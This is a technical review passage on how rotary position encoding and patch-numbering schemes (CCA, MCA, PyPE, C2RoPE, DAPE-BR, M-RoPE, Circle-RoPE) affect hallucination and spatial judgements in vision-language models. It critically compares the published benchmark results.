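Cui and colleagues made two edits in the language model. They first swapped the tokens' indices without moving the tokens, which changes the RoPE distances but not the mask. They also moved tokens within the sequence while keeping each token's index, so that only the mask changed. The experiment with reversed patches needed to separate the effects of RoPE and the mask in this way.

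Neither edit changed many answers about left and right. Moving the tokens to mirrored columns changed 2.3 to 2.9 per cent of the answers in Qwen2.5-VL, fewer than reversing the rows did (3.7 to 4.4 per cent), although the order of the rows should not affect left and right. The test of the indices is weak in Qwen2.5-VL because the width index produces almost no rotation. The test is stronger in InternVL3, which has a single index per token. Mirroring each row changed its rotation angles by 0.32 radians on average, but only 2.5 per cent of the smaller model's answers changed.

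The row edit in InternVL3 is close to the missing test of whether RoPE causes the vertical bias. In this experiment, InternVL3-2B had 256 image tokens in 16 rows of 16. Reversing the row indices gives the top row the indices next to the text and moves the bottom row 240 steps farther away, without changing the mask. Only 4.2 per cent of the up–down answers changed, or 12.6 per cent when the two answer options appeared in the opposite order. If the model could barely see patches far from the text, the edit should have changed more answers.

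That result doesn't rule out RoPE as the cause in LLaVA-1.5. InternVL3 was trained with varying steps between the indices of image tokens, which may have made it less sensitive to them. The questions were also limited to those the model could answer in both orientations, so they were probably among the easier ones. A moderate loss of attention might not change those answers, but it could change answers about a small object that the model barely recognises.

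#### Rows and token order in Qwen2.5-VL

Token order affected up–down answers more than left–right answers. When Cui and colleagues reversed the rows in the sequence but kept each token's index, 16.9 per cent of all up–down answers changed in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 18.7 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model. Swapping the row indices without moving the tokens changed 5.2 and 11.6 per cent, respectively.

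This suggests that what each patch can attend to affects vertical judgements more than RoPE distance does, at least in these two models. But much of the effect could be disruption, because reading the patches column by column instead of row by row, which doesn't turn the picture upside down, changed 15.4 per cent of the up–down answers in the larger model. Cui and colleagues don't claim that the language model uses the order of the rows to tell up from down.

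Models also tend to judge objects higher in the picture to be farther away. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the rows in the encoder's position code changed 43.9 per cent of answers about depth on a held-out set of questions, compared with 6.1 per cent for mirroring the row indices in the language model. The encoder's position code again matters more than the language model's, although randomly shuffling the encoder's rows pushed the changed answers in the same direction as mirroring them did.

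The language model can make some use of position when the encoder provides none. With the encoder's column code removed, left–right accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. Each model still answered a few questions correctly for both orientations (47 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 44 for InternVL3-2B). Mirroring the order and indices of the tokens together changed about 30 per cent of those answers.

#### What the mirrored codes leave open

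All these figures measure changes in answers about how two objects are arranged. Cui and colleagues didn't measure attention or move an object up and down the picture to see where the model recognises it best. Locating an object is a different task from detecting it, so a model could tell left from right entirely from the encoder's code and still attend too little to the top of the image.

Cui and colleagues note that their results seem at odds with the pilot experiment by Xing and colleagues, in which reversing the patches affected hallucination. They suggest that the models, the tasks, the kind of edit or the axis could explain the difference. The experiments also differ in timing. Xing and colleagues trained a model on the reversed order, so its weights could adapt to the new distances over 20,000 steps, while Cui and colleagues edited models already trained on the usual order. A preference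 that training builds up around RoPE might show when a model is trained on the reversed order but hardly at all when a trained model is edited.

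## Can patches be renumbered so that they lie nearer the text?

Giving patches smaller position indices can bring the whole image within a few steps of the question. Three teams have each trained models that do this by numbering patches from the edge of the image inwards. Two report captions with fewer invented objects. However, most of the improvement they report on POPE comes from comparison with a weak baseline, and one team's own tests show that shorter distances can't be the whole explanation.

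### Numbering the rings

Xing and colleagues call their scheme Concentric Causal Attention (CCA). It treats the grid as a set of square rings. Every patch on the outermost ring gets index 1, every patch on the next ring gets 2, and so on to the four patches in the centre, which have the highest index. The text continues from there. On a grid of 6 by 6 patches, the raster indices (left) and the CCA indices (right) are

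$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&2&3&4&5&6\\ 7&8&9&10&11&12\\ 13&14&15&16&17&18\\ 19&20&21&22&23&24\\ 25&26&27&28&29&30\\ 31&32&33&34&35&36 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1&1&1\\ 1&2&2&2&2&1\\ 1&2&3&3&2&1\\ 1&2&3&3&2&1\\ 1&2&2&2&2&1\\ 1&1&1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the patch in row *r* and column *c* of an *n* by *n* grid, the CCA index is the smallest of four numbers, which count the rows or columns to each edge:

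$$\text{index}(r,c) = \min(r,\; c,\; n+1-r,\; n+1-c)$$

Renumbering can reduce the number of position indices for LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 patches from 576 to 12. The first question token then has index 13, so it is at most 12 steps from any patch.

The renumbering also changes the causal mask. A patch can still attend only to patches whose index is no higher than its own, but many patches now share an index and can attend to one another. On the small grid, each of the 20 patches in the outer ring can attend to all 20, each of the 12 in the next ring to 32, and each of the 4 central ones to all 36. The average is 25.8 patches, compared with 18.5 in raster order. In LLaVA-1.5, the top-left patch can attend to all 92 border patches, whereas in raster order it can attend only to itself.

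Once the indices and the mask are set, also moving the tokens in the sequence makes no difference. CCA always changes the indices and the mask together, and Xing and colleagues don't test either change alone.

### Counting steps from the corners

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues considered the rings a heuristic and wanted to derive the indices from a measure of distance. Their Manhattan Causal Attention (MCA) takes its name from Manhattan distance, the number of steps between two cells for someone who moves only along rows and columns. It divides the picture into four quarters. The outer corner of each quarter has the coordinates (0, 0), every step towards the middle of the picture adds 1 to a coordinate, and the index is the sum of the two coordinates:

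$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&1&2&2&1&0\\ 1&2&3&3&2&1\\ 2&3&4&4&3&2\\ 2&3&4&4&3&2\\ 1&2&3&3&2&1\\ 0&1&2&2&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

On 24 by 24 patches the indices run from 0 to 22, which makes 23 of them. (The paper's comparison gives 526 indices for raster order, evidently a misprint for 576.)

The difference between two of these indices is often not the Manhattan distance between the patches. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compute it as

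$$(x_j - x_i) + (y_j - y_i)$$

without taking absolute values, so a step inwards along a row cancels a step outwards along a column. The patches at (0, 2) and (2, 0) in the same quarter are four steps apart but share index 2. All four corners of the picture share index 0. The formula gives the true distance only when both patches are in the same quarter and neither coordinate of the inner one is smaller.

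MCA's mask follows the same rule as CCA's, but with the new indices. If patches with equal indices can attend to one another, each corner patch of the small grid attends to the four corners, and patches in successive groups attend to 12, 24, 32 and all 36 patches, an average of 22.2 per patch.

### How much nearer the patches are

The table gives the distance from the first question token on LLaVA-1.5's grid.

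| Patch | Row, column | Raster | CCA | MCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 1 | 576 | 12 | 23 |
| Middle of the top edge | 1, 12 | 565 | 12 | 12 |
| Halfway from that corner to the centre | 6, 6 | 451 | 7 | 13 |
| Near the centre | 12, 12 | 301 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 24, 1 | 24 | 12 | 23 |
| Bottom right | 24, 24 | 1 | 12 | 23 |

Under either scheme only 11 of the 576 patches, those at the right end of the bottom row, move farther from the text.

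The rotary formula predicts a much gentler slope over these distances. In the case most favourable to decay, a strongly matching head gives the nearest patch about 19 times the weight of the farthest in raster order, but about 3.4 times with CCA and 4.7 times with MCA. For the hundredth text token, the ratio is about 3 in raster order. With renumbering, the smooth part of the curve leaves a difference of less than 10 per cent, although the ripple from the fast pairs remains.

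Both schemes put the centre of the picture next to the text in their numbering and the corners farthest away, so they may replace any preference for the bottom of the picture with a weaker one for the middle.

### Indices that change from layer to layer

*Advancing General Multimodal Capability of Vision-language Models with Pyramid-descent Visual Position Encoding* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) maps attention in all 32 layers of two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one with raster indices and one with rings, as they describe a picture. In the first layer, the rings directed attention to more relevant areas. From the third layer on, both versions kept attending to much the same few patches until the last layer. Chen and colleagues call these patches anchor tokens and link them to hallucination, because the model neglects finer detail elsewhere. The maps cover only a handful of pictures, but they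 suggest that renumbering alters attention most in the first layer, where Xing and colleagues had measured it.

Their scheme, PyPE, starts with the same rings as CCA and merges them from the centre outwards as the tokens pass through the layers. It sets a maximum index *P*, initially half the number of rows. Every *t* layers *P* falls by 1, and each patch's index is its ring number or *P*, whichever is smaller. On the 6 by 6 grid, the three stages are

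$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1&1&1\\ 1&2&2&2&2&1\\ 1&2&3&3&2&1\\ 1&2&3&3&2&1\\ 1&2&2&2&2&1\\ 1&1&1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1&1&1\\ 1&2&2&2&2&1\\ 1&2&2&2&2&1\\ 1&2&2&2&2&1\\ 1&2&2&2&2&1\\ 1&1&1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1&1&1\\ 1&1&1&1&1&1\\ 1&1&1&1&1&1\\ 1&1&1&1&1&1\\ 1&1&1&1&1&1\\ 1&1&1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

(The printed pseudocode starts one ring too far in. The matrices follow the paper's description, in which a maximum of 1 gives every patch the same index.)

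The program rebuilds the causal mask each time *P* falls. In the middle stage on the small grid, the outer 20 patches attend to one another and the inner 16 attend to every patch. In the last stage, every patch attends to every other, as if the image had no causal mask. With *t* = 2, the value Chen and colleagues prefer, *P* falls from 12 to 1 by about the 22nd layer of LLaVA-1.5, so roughly the last third of the layers treat all patch positions alike. If the text always starts one step after the highest patch index, the image border also moves closer to the text in each stage, from 12 steps away to 1.

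### Keeping the raster index and adding coordinates

Ye and colleagues took a more cautious approach with C2RoPE, which they developed for LLaVA-3D. Each image token keeps its raster index *m* and gains two coordinates, *x* and *y*, counted from the centre of the picture. Of the 128 entries in a query or key, the first 96 rotate according to *m* and the last 32 according to *x* and *y* in turn. Ye and colleagues chose the last entries, which rotate most slowly, to preserve the fast rotations with which the language model had learned word order.

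The coordinates have little effect under that choice. With a base of 10,000, the fastest of those 16 pairs turns 0.001 radians per step, so across a picture 24 patches wide the coordinates change no angle by more than about 1.3 degrees. The scheme may have a larger effect by removing the raster index from these slow pairs. LLaVA-3D reads 16 views of 576 patches each, or 9,216 patches in all, and over that distance the raster index would turn the fastest of these pairs by more than a full circle.

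C2RoPE also replaces the mask. It orders patches by Chebyshev distance from the centre (the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances), so the groups are the same square rings as in CCA. On ScanQA, a set of questions about indoor scenes, the share of answers that exactly matched a reference rose from 27.0 to 31.3 per cent. On the test questions of SQA3D, a similar benchmark, it rose only from 55.6 to 56.8. Ye and colleagues also fitted CCA and MCA to LLaVA-3D. CCA scored 56.2 and MCA 55.5 on the test questions, and both scored 50.9 on the validation questions, slightly below the unmodified model's 51.5. Shortening the distance did little for LLaVA-3D, even though its sequences are 16 times longer than LLaVA-1.5's, so decay should hurt it more.

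### Fewer invented objects in captions

All three teams that worked with LLaVA-1.5 trained it in the usual two stages, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 conversations. The schemes add little computation because they don't lengthen the sequence. Xing and colleagues needed about 95 hours on four graphics cards.

The table shows CHAIR results before and after the change for long captions written with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Recall is the percentage of objects in the picture that the captions mention.

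| Model and scheme | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CCA | 46.2 → 43.0 | 12.9 → 11.5 | 80.3 → 80.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MCA | 47.0 → 38.0 | 13.8 → 10.9 | 76.6 → 76.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, MCA | 44.0 → 37.2 | 12.7 → 10.3 | 77.3 → 78.0 |
| InternVL-7B, MCA | 45.8 → 44.9 | 12.9 → 12.3 | 79.1 → 80.3 |

Recall held steady or rose, and on LLaVA-1.5-7B the captions stayed within about two words of their former length. This suggests that the drop in CHAIR scores did not come from shorter or less detailed captions, which can also lower them.

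The size of CCA's effect is uncertain. Xing and colleagues used 500 photographs, so a drop of 3.2 points in CHAIR-S means 16 fewer captions with an invented object. With beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and chooses the most probable, CHAIR-S fell from 49.4 to 48.6, a difference of only 4 captions. For captions limited to 64 tokens, CHAIR-S fell by 2.8 points with greedy decoding and 2.2 with beam search. Each result comes from a single training run.

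MCA's drop of 9 points is harder to attribute to chance, and the 13-billion-parameter model has a similar drop. But the evidence that MCA is better than CCA is weaker than the scores of 38.0 and 43.0 make it seem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report the same four caption figures for CCA as the original paper, but their baseline recall is 76.6 instead of 80.3, so the two teams probably used different photographs or settings.

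InternVL-7B hardly improved, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues take even this small gain as a sign that the method generalises. InternVL-7B connects the image to the language model through QLLaMA, a component built from a language model, whereas LLaVA-1.5 uses a small projector. If QLLaMA mixes the patches before the language model receives them, its output tokens no longer correspond to places on a grid, and numbering them by distance from a corner would mean little.

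### The POPE baseline

On POPE questions about photographs from COCO, CCA appears to raise accuracy from 81.38 to 86.86 per cent and F1 from 79.65 to 85.54. On two other collections of photographs, accuracy rises by 7.86 and 6.70 points. Xing and colleagues measured the CCA scores but copied the baselines from the paper that introduced VCD, a method that changes how a model selects each word.

The decoding method affects these baselines. Sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same model scores lower on yes-or-no questions than it does with greedy decoding. If "yes" is right and the model gives it a probability of 80 per cent, greedy decoding always answers "yes", while sampling gives a wrong answer a fifth of the time.

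*DAPE-BR* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with both sampling and beam search. The sampling scores almost match the baseline that Xing and colleagues copied, and beam search raises accuracy by 4 points over sampling. The table compares POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B from four papers. The accuracies for Chen and colleagues are averages of their scores for the three kinds of absent object.

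| Source | Version of the model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Raster, copied baseline | 81.38 | 79.65 |
| Xing and colleagues | CCA | 86.86 | 85.54 |
| Xie and colleagues | Raster, sampling | 81.46 | 79.76 |
| Xie and colleagues | Raster, beam search | 85.43 | 83.94 |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Raster, labelled greedy | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Raster, beam search | 86.0 | 84.9 |
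| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | MCA | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Raster | 87.03 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Rings, as in CCA | 86.55 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | PyPE | 87.12 | – |

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues claim a gain of 6.7 points in both accuracy and F1 over greedy decoding. For answers as short as "yes" or "no", greedy decoding and beam search should nearly always choose the same word, so a gap of more than 5 points between them is implausible. The row labelled greedy looks like a sampled result. Their baseline of 82.7 per cent accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter model also looks sampled, because Chen and colleagues measured 87.5 per cent for a raster model of that size.

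CCA's accuracy and F1 are both within a point of the 85.9 that Zhao, Yuan and colleagues list for the unmodified model. Compared with the beam-search baselines in the table, CCA is about 1.4 points more accurate and MCA is 0.5 points more accurate. Neither the CCA paper nor the MCA paper specifies how its new model's POPE answers were decoded, so even these comparisons may mix decoding methods.

Chen and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because they tested all versions with the same software and the same training data. Ring numbering scored half a point lower than raster order on POPE, and the gap was the same at 13 billion parameters. The raster model may be the released LLaVA-1.5 rather than a newly trained one, since their scores on two other benchmarks match to the decimal, but the training recipe is the same. On this evidence, ring numbering has no established benefit on POPE.

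The same problem affects MME, a set of yes-or-no tests of perception. On its four parts about the existence, number, position and colour of objects, Xing and colleagues report a rise from 565.33 to 641.66 points, again with copied baselines. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report 650.00 for MCA. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the raster model scored 651.66 on the same four parts and the version with rings scored 646.66.

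A few of CCA's gains reappear in that experiment. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rings raised accuracy from 50.3 to 52.5 per cent on VizWiz, which consists of questions blind people asked about their own photographs, and from 66.8 to 68.7 per cent on ScienceQA. At 13 billion parameters, the VizWiz gain held, but accuracy on ScienceQA fell by about a point. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, the rings lowered accuracy at both sizes, by 1.6 and 3.6 points.

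### PyPE's own results

PyPE did better than plain rings in most of these tests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the MME perception score rose from 1,510.72 with raster order to 1,542.19, and accuracy rose to 53.1 per cent on VizWiz and 69.5 per cent on ScienceQA. The POPE score hardly changed. Chen and colleagues present hallucination as one of the problems that PyPE addresses, but they don't report CHAIR scores. Their only evidence that PyPE reduces invented objects in descriptions is a few examples.

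The gain on MME also depends on the interval *t*. With PyPE, the 7-billion-parameter model beat raster order at *t* = 2 but scored slightly below it at intervals of 1, 3 and 4 (1,507, 1,504 and 1,497). The 3-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, but the 13-billion-parameter model beat raster order at every interval. Chen and colleagues compared the intervals on four of the benchmarks they also use to show PyPE's advantage, so part of that advantage could come from choosing the best of several runs.

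### Does shorter distance explain the improvement?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation with two other ways of placing the origins, to find out what the placement contributes. The first counts outwards from the centre of the picture, which reverses MCA's indices and puts the corners next to the text. The second counts from both the corners and the centre, so the highest indices lie in a band about halfway between them.

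The table adds the average distance from the first question token, calculated from each scheme's indices on the 24 by 24 grid.

| Scheme | Nearest the text | Indices | Average distance | CHAIR-S | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster | Bottom right | 576 | 288.5 | 47.0 | 76.6 |
| CCA | Centre | 12 | 8.5 | 43.0 | 80.4 |
| MCA | Centre | 23 | 12.0 | 38.0 | 76.6 |
| MCA reversed | Corners | 23 | 12.0 | 50.8 | 74.9 |
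| Corners and centre as origins | Band between them | 12 | 5.0 | 52.4 | 81.9 |

Shorter distance is not enough to lower CHAIR-S. The scheme with two kinds of origin puts patches only 5 steps from the text on average, yet it has the highest (worst) CHAIR-S. Comparing MCA with its reversal is an even closer test, because both have the same number of patches at every distance from 1 to 23. Their CHAIR-S still differs by almost 13 points, and the reversed version is worse than raster order.

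The scheme with two kinds of origin has higher recall, meaning that its captions mention more of the objects that are in the pictures. They may mention more things of every kind, which would raise CHAIR-S. Of the objects they mention, 14.2 per cent are invented, close to the 13.8 per cent for raster order. Higher recall cannot explain the reversed version's result, because its recall is lower than MCA's.

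Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, which may explain the difference. MCA places the centre within a few steps of the text, while its reversal places the centre farthest away. Chen and colleagues object to CCA on these grounds, saying it assumes that everything relevant to the question is at the centre. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also describe CCA as a heuristic that steers attention to the middle of the image, but MCA gives its highest index to the same four central patches.

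The mask could also be responsible. Under MCA the central patches can attend to the whole picture, and the text comes right after them. In the reversed version, if the mask follows the indices, the corner patches can attend to the whole picture and the central ones only to one another. The model would then have to recognise a subject in the middle from vectors that carry no information about the rest of the scene. Since the index and the mask change together in every row of the table, the ablation can't show which of them matters.

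To test whether the centre gets an unfair advantage, an experimenter could crop ordinary photographs so that the main object lies near a corner, then measure CHAIR again. If MCA's benefit disappeared or reversed, that would mean it came from the way photographs are usually composed. Xing and colleagues report their pasted-object experiment only for raster and reversed order, and repeating it with the finished CCA model would also help.

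### Patches that share an index

CCA has only 12 indices for 576 patches, so most patches can no longer be distinguished by position. Xie and colleagues object that this merges distant regions. Two patches on opposite sides of a ring share an index, while neighbouring patches on adjacent rings have different ones. The rings also vary in size, from 92 patches in the outermost to 4 in the innermost.

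Flipping the picture from left to right or from top to bottom leaves every CCA index and every entry of the mask unchanged. The same is true of MCA and PyPE. The language model can therefore tell left from right, or top from bottom, only from the patch vectors themselves. These vectors contain position information from the vision encoder, and Cui and colleagues found that most left–right answers depend on it, so losing direction in the numbering may do little harm in practice.

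DAPE-BR, the alternative that Xie and colleagues propose, keeps the bottom-right patch next to the text, as in raster order. For a patch *a* rows and *b* columns away from that corner, it averages three distances, the straight-line, Manhattan and Chebyshev ones:

$$D = \frac{1}{3}\left(\sqrt{a^2+b^2} + (a+b) + \max(a,b)\right)$$

The program ranks all patches from the farthest to the nearest and gives each successive group of patches the next index. With groups of four, as in the paper's example, 576 patches need about 144 indices. Larger groups would bring the scheme closer to CCA, and groups of one would give every patch its own index. The mask again lets each patch attend only to patches with an equal or lower index.

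This design reduces the sharing but doesn't eliminate it. The top-right and bottom-left corners are at opposite ends of the picture, but they get the same or neighbouring indices because they are equally far from the bottom-right corner. The order also still favours the bottom right, which remains nearest the text.

Xie and colleagues keep that corner in place so that the model can use the new indices without retraining. When they gave CCA's indices to the released LLaVA-1.5 with no further training, accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 66.80 to 53.54 per cent. With DAPE-BR it was 68.32, and the CCA model trained on its own indices reached 69.86. But on POPE, untrained CCA scored 86.50 per cent, almost as much as the trained version's 86.86, while DAPE-BR scored 88.25. A change that lowers ScienceQA accuracy by 13 points barely affects the POPE score, so POPE is a poor test of whether a numbering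 scheme suits a model.

If shared indices blur the layout of a picture, the model should do worse on tasks that depend on detail or on telling similar things apart. Chen and colleagues tested several such tasks, and the table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Raster | Rings | PyPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (MME, out of 200) | 158.3 | 153.3 | 155.0 |
| Reading text in photographs (TextVQA, accuracy) | 46.2 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
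| RefCOCO (validation, CIDEr) | 34.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| RefCOCO+ (validation, CIDEr) | 34.3 | 32.7 | 34.2 |
| RefCOCOg (validation, CIDEr) | 61.2 | 59.7 | 64.6 |

The scores in the last three rows reflect how well the model describes particular objects, because CIDEr measures how closely a model's wording matches descriptions written by people. Chen and colleagues present these rows as a test of locating objects, but the scores don't directly show whether the model can find them. Rings scored below raster order on all eight parts of these datasets at 7 billion parameters and on seven of the eight at 13 billion. Results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

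On reading text, rings scored 0.1 to 0.5 points lower than raster order at all three model sizes. Xing and colleagues also found that the TextVQA score fell, from 58.2 to 57.8 per cent. The effect on counting was inconsistent across model sizes. With rings, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 17 points, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 5, and the 13-billion-parameter model gained 25.

The losses in description and reading fit the objection, but PyPE's results don't. It merges more patches at each layer until they all have the same index, yet it scored higher than plain rings in every row of the table. It also read text slightly better than raster order in the two smaller models and in the 13-billion-parameter model, where it scored 48.9 per cent against 48.6.

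## Can every patch be put at the same distance from the text?

RoPE can treat every patch as equally far from the text only if all patches share one position index, or if the model uses one set of indices when text attends to patches and another when patches attend to one another. Most published schemes do neither. Multimodal RoPE (M-RoPE), which the Qwen-VL models use, shrinks the differences in the patches' distances from the text but doesn't remove them. Circle-RoPE equalises a kind of distance that the rotary formula doesn't use.

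### Why one set of indices can't do both

The ideal scheme would put every patch at the same distance from the text while preserving the patches' positions relative to one another. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Circle-RoPE*, illustrate the problem with a question about what religion is displayed "high on the clock tower". In raster order, the top of the tower is farther from these words than an unrelated patch at the bottom of the picture. The patches showing the tower are also at different distances from the same word, although they belong to one object.

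With a single index per token, the two aims conflict. If a text token has index 20 and two patches have indices 10 and 14, the patches are at distances 10 and 6 from the text token. To make those distances equal, the patches must have the same index, but then the distance between the patches is 0.

Three indices per token might seem to offer a way out, since many points in space can be equally far from a given point. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, prove that they don't. Let *x* be a text token, *a* and *b* two patches, and *p* the list of a token's indices. Because rotations add up, the rotation between the patches follows from their rotations relative to the text:

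$$R(p_b-p_a) = R(p_a-p_x)^{\top}\, R(p_b-p_x)$$

If both patches have the same rotation relative to the text, the first factor on the right undoes the second. This leaves no rotation on the left side, so RoPE encodes no difference in position between the two patches. The reverse also holds. The result applies to any choice of indices and any division of the fast and slow pairs among them, as long as each patch has only one set of indices.

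### One index for the whole image

The simplest scheme gives every image token the same index, despite this loss. Zhu, Bai and colleagues called it Balanced Position Assignment in the first version of their paper, and Wang and colleagues note that an existing model, mPLUG-Owl3, also works this way. Neither LLaVA-NeXT nor Qwen2.5-VL-7B had been trained with a shared index when the scheme was tested on them. It evened out LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy across the 3 by 3 grid, perhaps only because the model answered yes more often, but it did not even out Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

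With a shared index, RoPE gives the language model no information about which patch is above or beside another. The model can still get some spatial information from the causal mask, which depends on token order, and from the patch vectors, which contain the position information that the vision encoder added. Cui and colleagues found that models get left and right mainly from the encoder, which suggests that a shared index might do little harm. But they also cite an experiment that randomly shuffled the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy hardly changed on CV-Bench, their main benchmark, but dropped sharply on an artificial benchmark without semantic shortcuts. The encoder's information was evidently not enough for the artificial benchmark.

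Wang and colleagues compared a shared index with M-RoPE and with their own scheme in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The shared index scored lower than M-RoPE on all five benchmarks, averaging 54.67 compared with 56.76. The largest gap was on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, where the shared index scored 75.50 and M-RoPE scored 78.22.

The size of this loss is uncertain because the scores in this comparison differ from the paper's main results in an unexplained pattern. Across the same five benchmarks, M-RoPE and Circle-RoPE both score exactly 1.00, 0.50, 1.00, 1.00 and 0 points lower in the comparison with the shared index than in the main results. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce identical differences for both schemes.

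### Three indices in the Qwen models

M-RoPE gives every token a time, a height and a width index. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), a text token's three indices are equal, so M-RoPE is equivalent to ordinary RoPE for text. All tokens of one image share a time index, while their height and width indices give the row and column. In a video, the time index increases from frame to frame.

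Each pair of entries in a query or key rotates according to only one of the three indices. *GIRAFFE* (2024) gives the split as 2:3:3, which assigns 16 of 64 pairs to time, 24 to height and 24 to width. The original version divides the pairs into consecutive blocks, with the fastest-rotating pairs assigned to time and the slowest to width.

Text after an image starts one step beyond the largest index used so far, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models*. Take a 672 by 672 pixel image, which Qwen2.5-VL turns into 24 by 24 tokens by merging blocks of 2 by 2 patches. If the image starts at index 0, every image token has time index 0, and the height and width indices run from 0 to 23. The first text token therefore has index 24 in all three. Its distance in (time, height, width) is (24, 24, 24) from the top-left image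 token and (24, 1, 1) from the bottom-right one.

The last two columns of the table show how much these steps could matter. They give attention weights as a percentage of the bottom-right token's weight, for the strongly matching head in the case most favourable to decay. The base is 1,000,000, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

| Image token | Steps in raster order | Steps in time, height, width | Weight, pairs in blocks | Weight, pairs interleaved |
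|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 576 | 24, 24, 24 | 95% | 47% |
| Top right | 553 | 24, 24, 1 | 95% | 73% |
| Near the centre | 301 | 24, 13, 13 | 99% | 54% |
| Bottom left | 24 | 24, 1, 24 | 100% | 65% |
| Bottom right | 1 | 24, 1, 1 | 100% | 100% |

Under M-RoPE with blocks, the top-left token gets 95 per cent of the bottom-right token's weight, whereas in raster order with the same base it would get only about an eighth. The weight still falls very gently from the bottom of the image to the top. The time index contributes nothing to the remaining difference because it is the same for the whole image, and the width pairs rotate too slowly to contribute noticeably.

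#### Interleaving the pairs

Huang and colleagues, several of whom work in Alibaba's Qwen team, criticise the division into blocks. It gives time only fast rotations, which they say makes attention fade quickly over a long video, and it gives height and width different rates of decay. Their alternative, MRoPE-Interleave, assigns pairs to time, height and width in turn, so that each index has fast, medium and slow pairs. The best division they found was 24 pairs for time and 20 each for height and width. *RIG-RoPE* (2026) notes that Qwen3-VL uses an interleaved M-RoPE.

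Faster pairs separate neighbouring rows and columns more sharply, but they also make the rotation between text and patches vary more across the image. In the table, where the last four pairs are assumed to be assigned to time, the top-left token's weight falls from 95 to 47 per cent of the bottom-right token's. The weights also don't rise steadily towards the text, because the fast pairs go through full turns within the image. For example, the token near the centre gets less weight than the one at the top right.

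This could help explain why Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy varied about twice as much across the 3 by 3 grid as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the calculation assumes that queries and keys are aligned in every pair.

#### Attention at the top left

Huang and colleagues also mapped attention under M-RoPE and found that it concentrates near the top-left corner of each image or video frame. For one map, they gave a model two copies of the same chart and asked it to describe both. Decay with distance can't explain the pattern, because the top-left token is the farthest from the text in both height and width. Huang and colleagues compare it to the attention sink that language models form at the start of a text.

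Their remedy, spatial-reset, starts the height and width indices at 0 for every image, wherever it appears in the conversation. They expect this to match the sink at the corner with the language model's existing bias toward small indices. With interleaved pairs, the share of attention on visual tokens in a set of document questions rose from 16.0 to 28.1 per cent in layer 20 and from 11.7 to 23.2 per cent in layer 28, but fell from 17.7 to 15.7 per cent in layer 12. These are totals for the whole image, so they don't show whether the corner lost its advantage.

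The reset starts the image's height and width indices again from 0, while text indices keep growing through the conversation. A thousand tokens of text before the image therefore put every patch about a thousand steps farther from the following text in height and width. Under ordinary M-RoPE, earlier text doesn't change these distances.

### Patches on a circle

Circle-RoPE treats the three indices of M-RoPE as coordinates in space. A text token has the same number in all three, so the text lies on a diagonal line. Wang and colleagues place the image tokens on a circle centered on that line, in a plane perpendicular to it. Every point on the circle is then equally far from any given point on the line, as the rim of a cone is equally far from its tip.

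To place a patch on the circle, they first find its direction from the centre of the picture and stretch these directions to cover a full turn. Patches on the same ray from the centre would share an angle, so they also calculate a second angle from the patch's place in raster order, spread evenly around the circle. The final angle φ is the average of the two. With a radius *R*, the patch's coordinates relative to the centre of the circle are

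$$P(\varphi) = \frac{R\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \frac{R\sin\varphi}{\sqrt{6}}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

A text token at (*m*, *m*, *m*) is √(*R*² + 3*m*²) from every one of these points.

Wang and colleagues measure unevenness with Per-Token Distance (PTD). For each text token *t*, they take the distance *d* to every image token *i* and average how far these distances deviate from their mean:

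$$\text{PTD} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{image}}\,N_{\text{text}}}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\left|d(t,i)-\bar{d}_t\right|$$

With 9 image tokens and 5 text tokens, PTD is 2.22 in raster order, 0.64 under M-RoPE, and 0 when the image tokens share one index or lie on the circle. For LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches in raster order, it would be 144.

#### Equal distance without equal rotation

Wang and colleagues argue that a PTD of 0 removes RoPE's positional preference among patches. Their argument treats the expected attention score as a function of straight-line distance. Liu and colleagues object that RoPE never computes this distance. Each pair of dimensions rotates according to one coordinate, so two patches at the same straight-line distance from the text can have different rotations.

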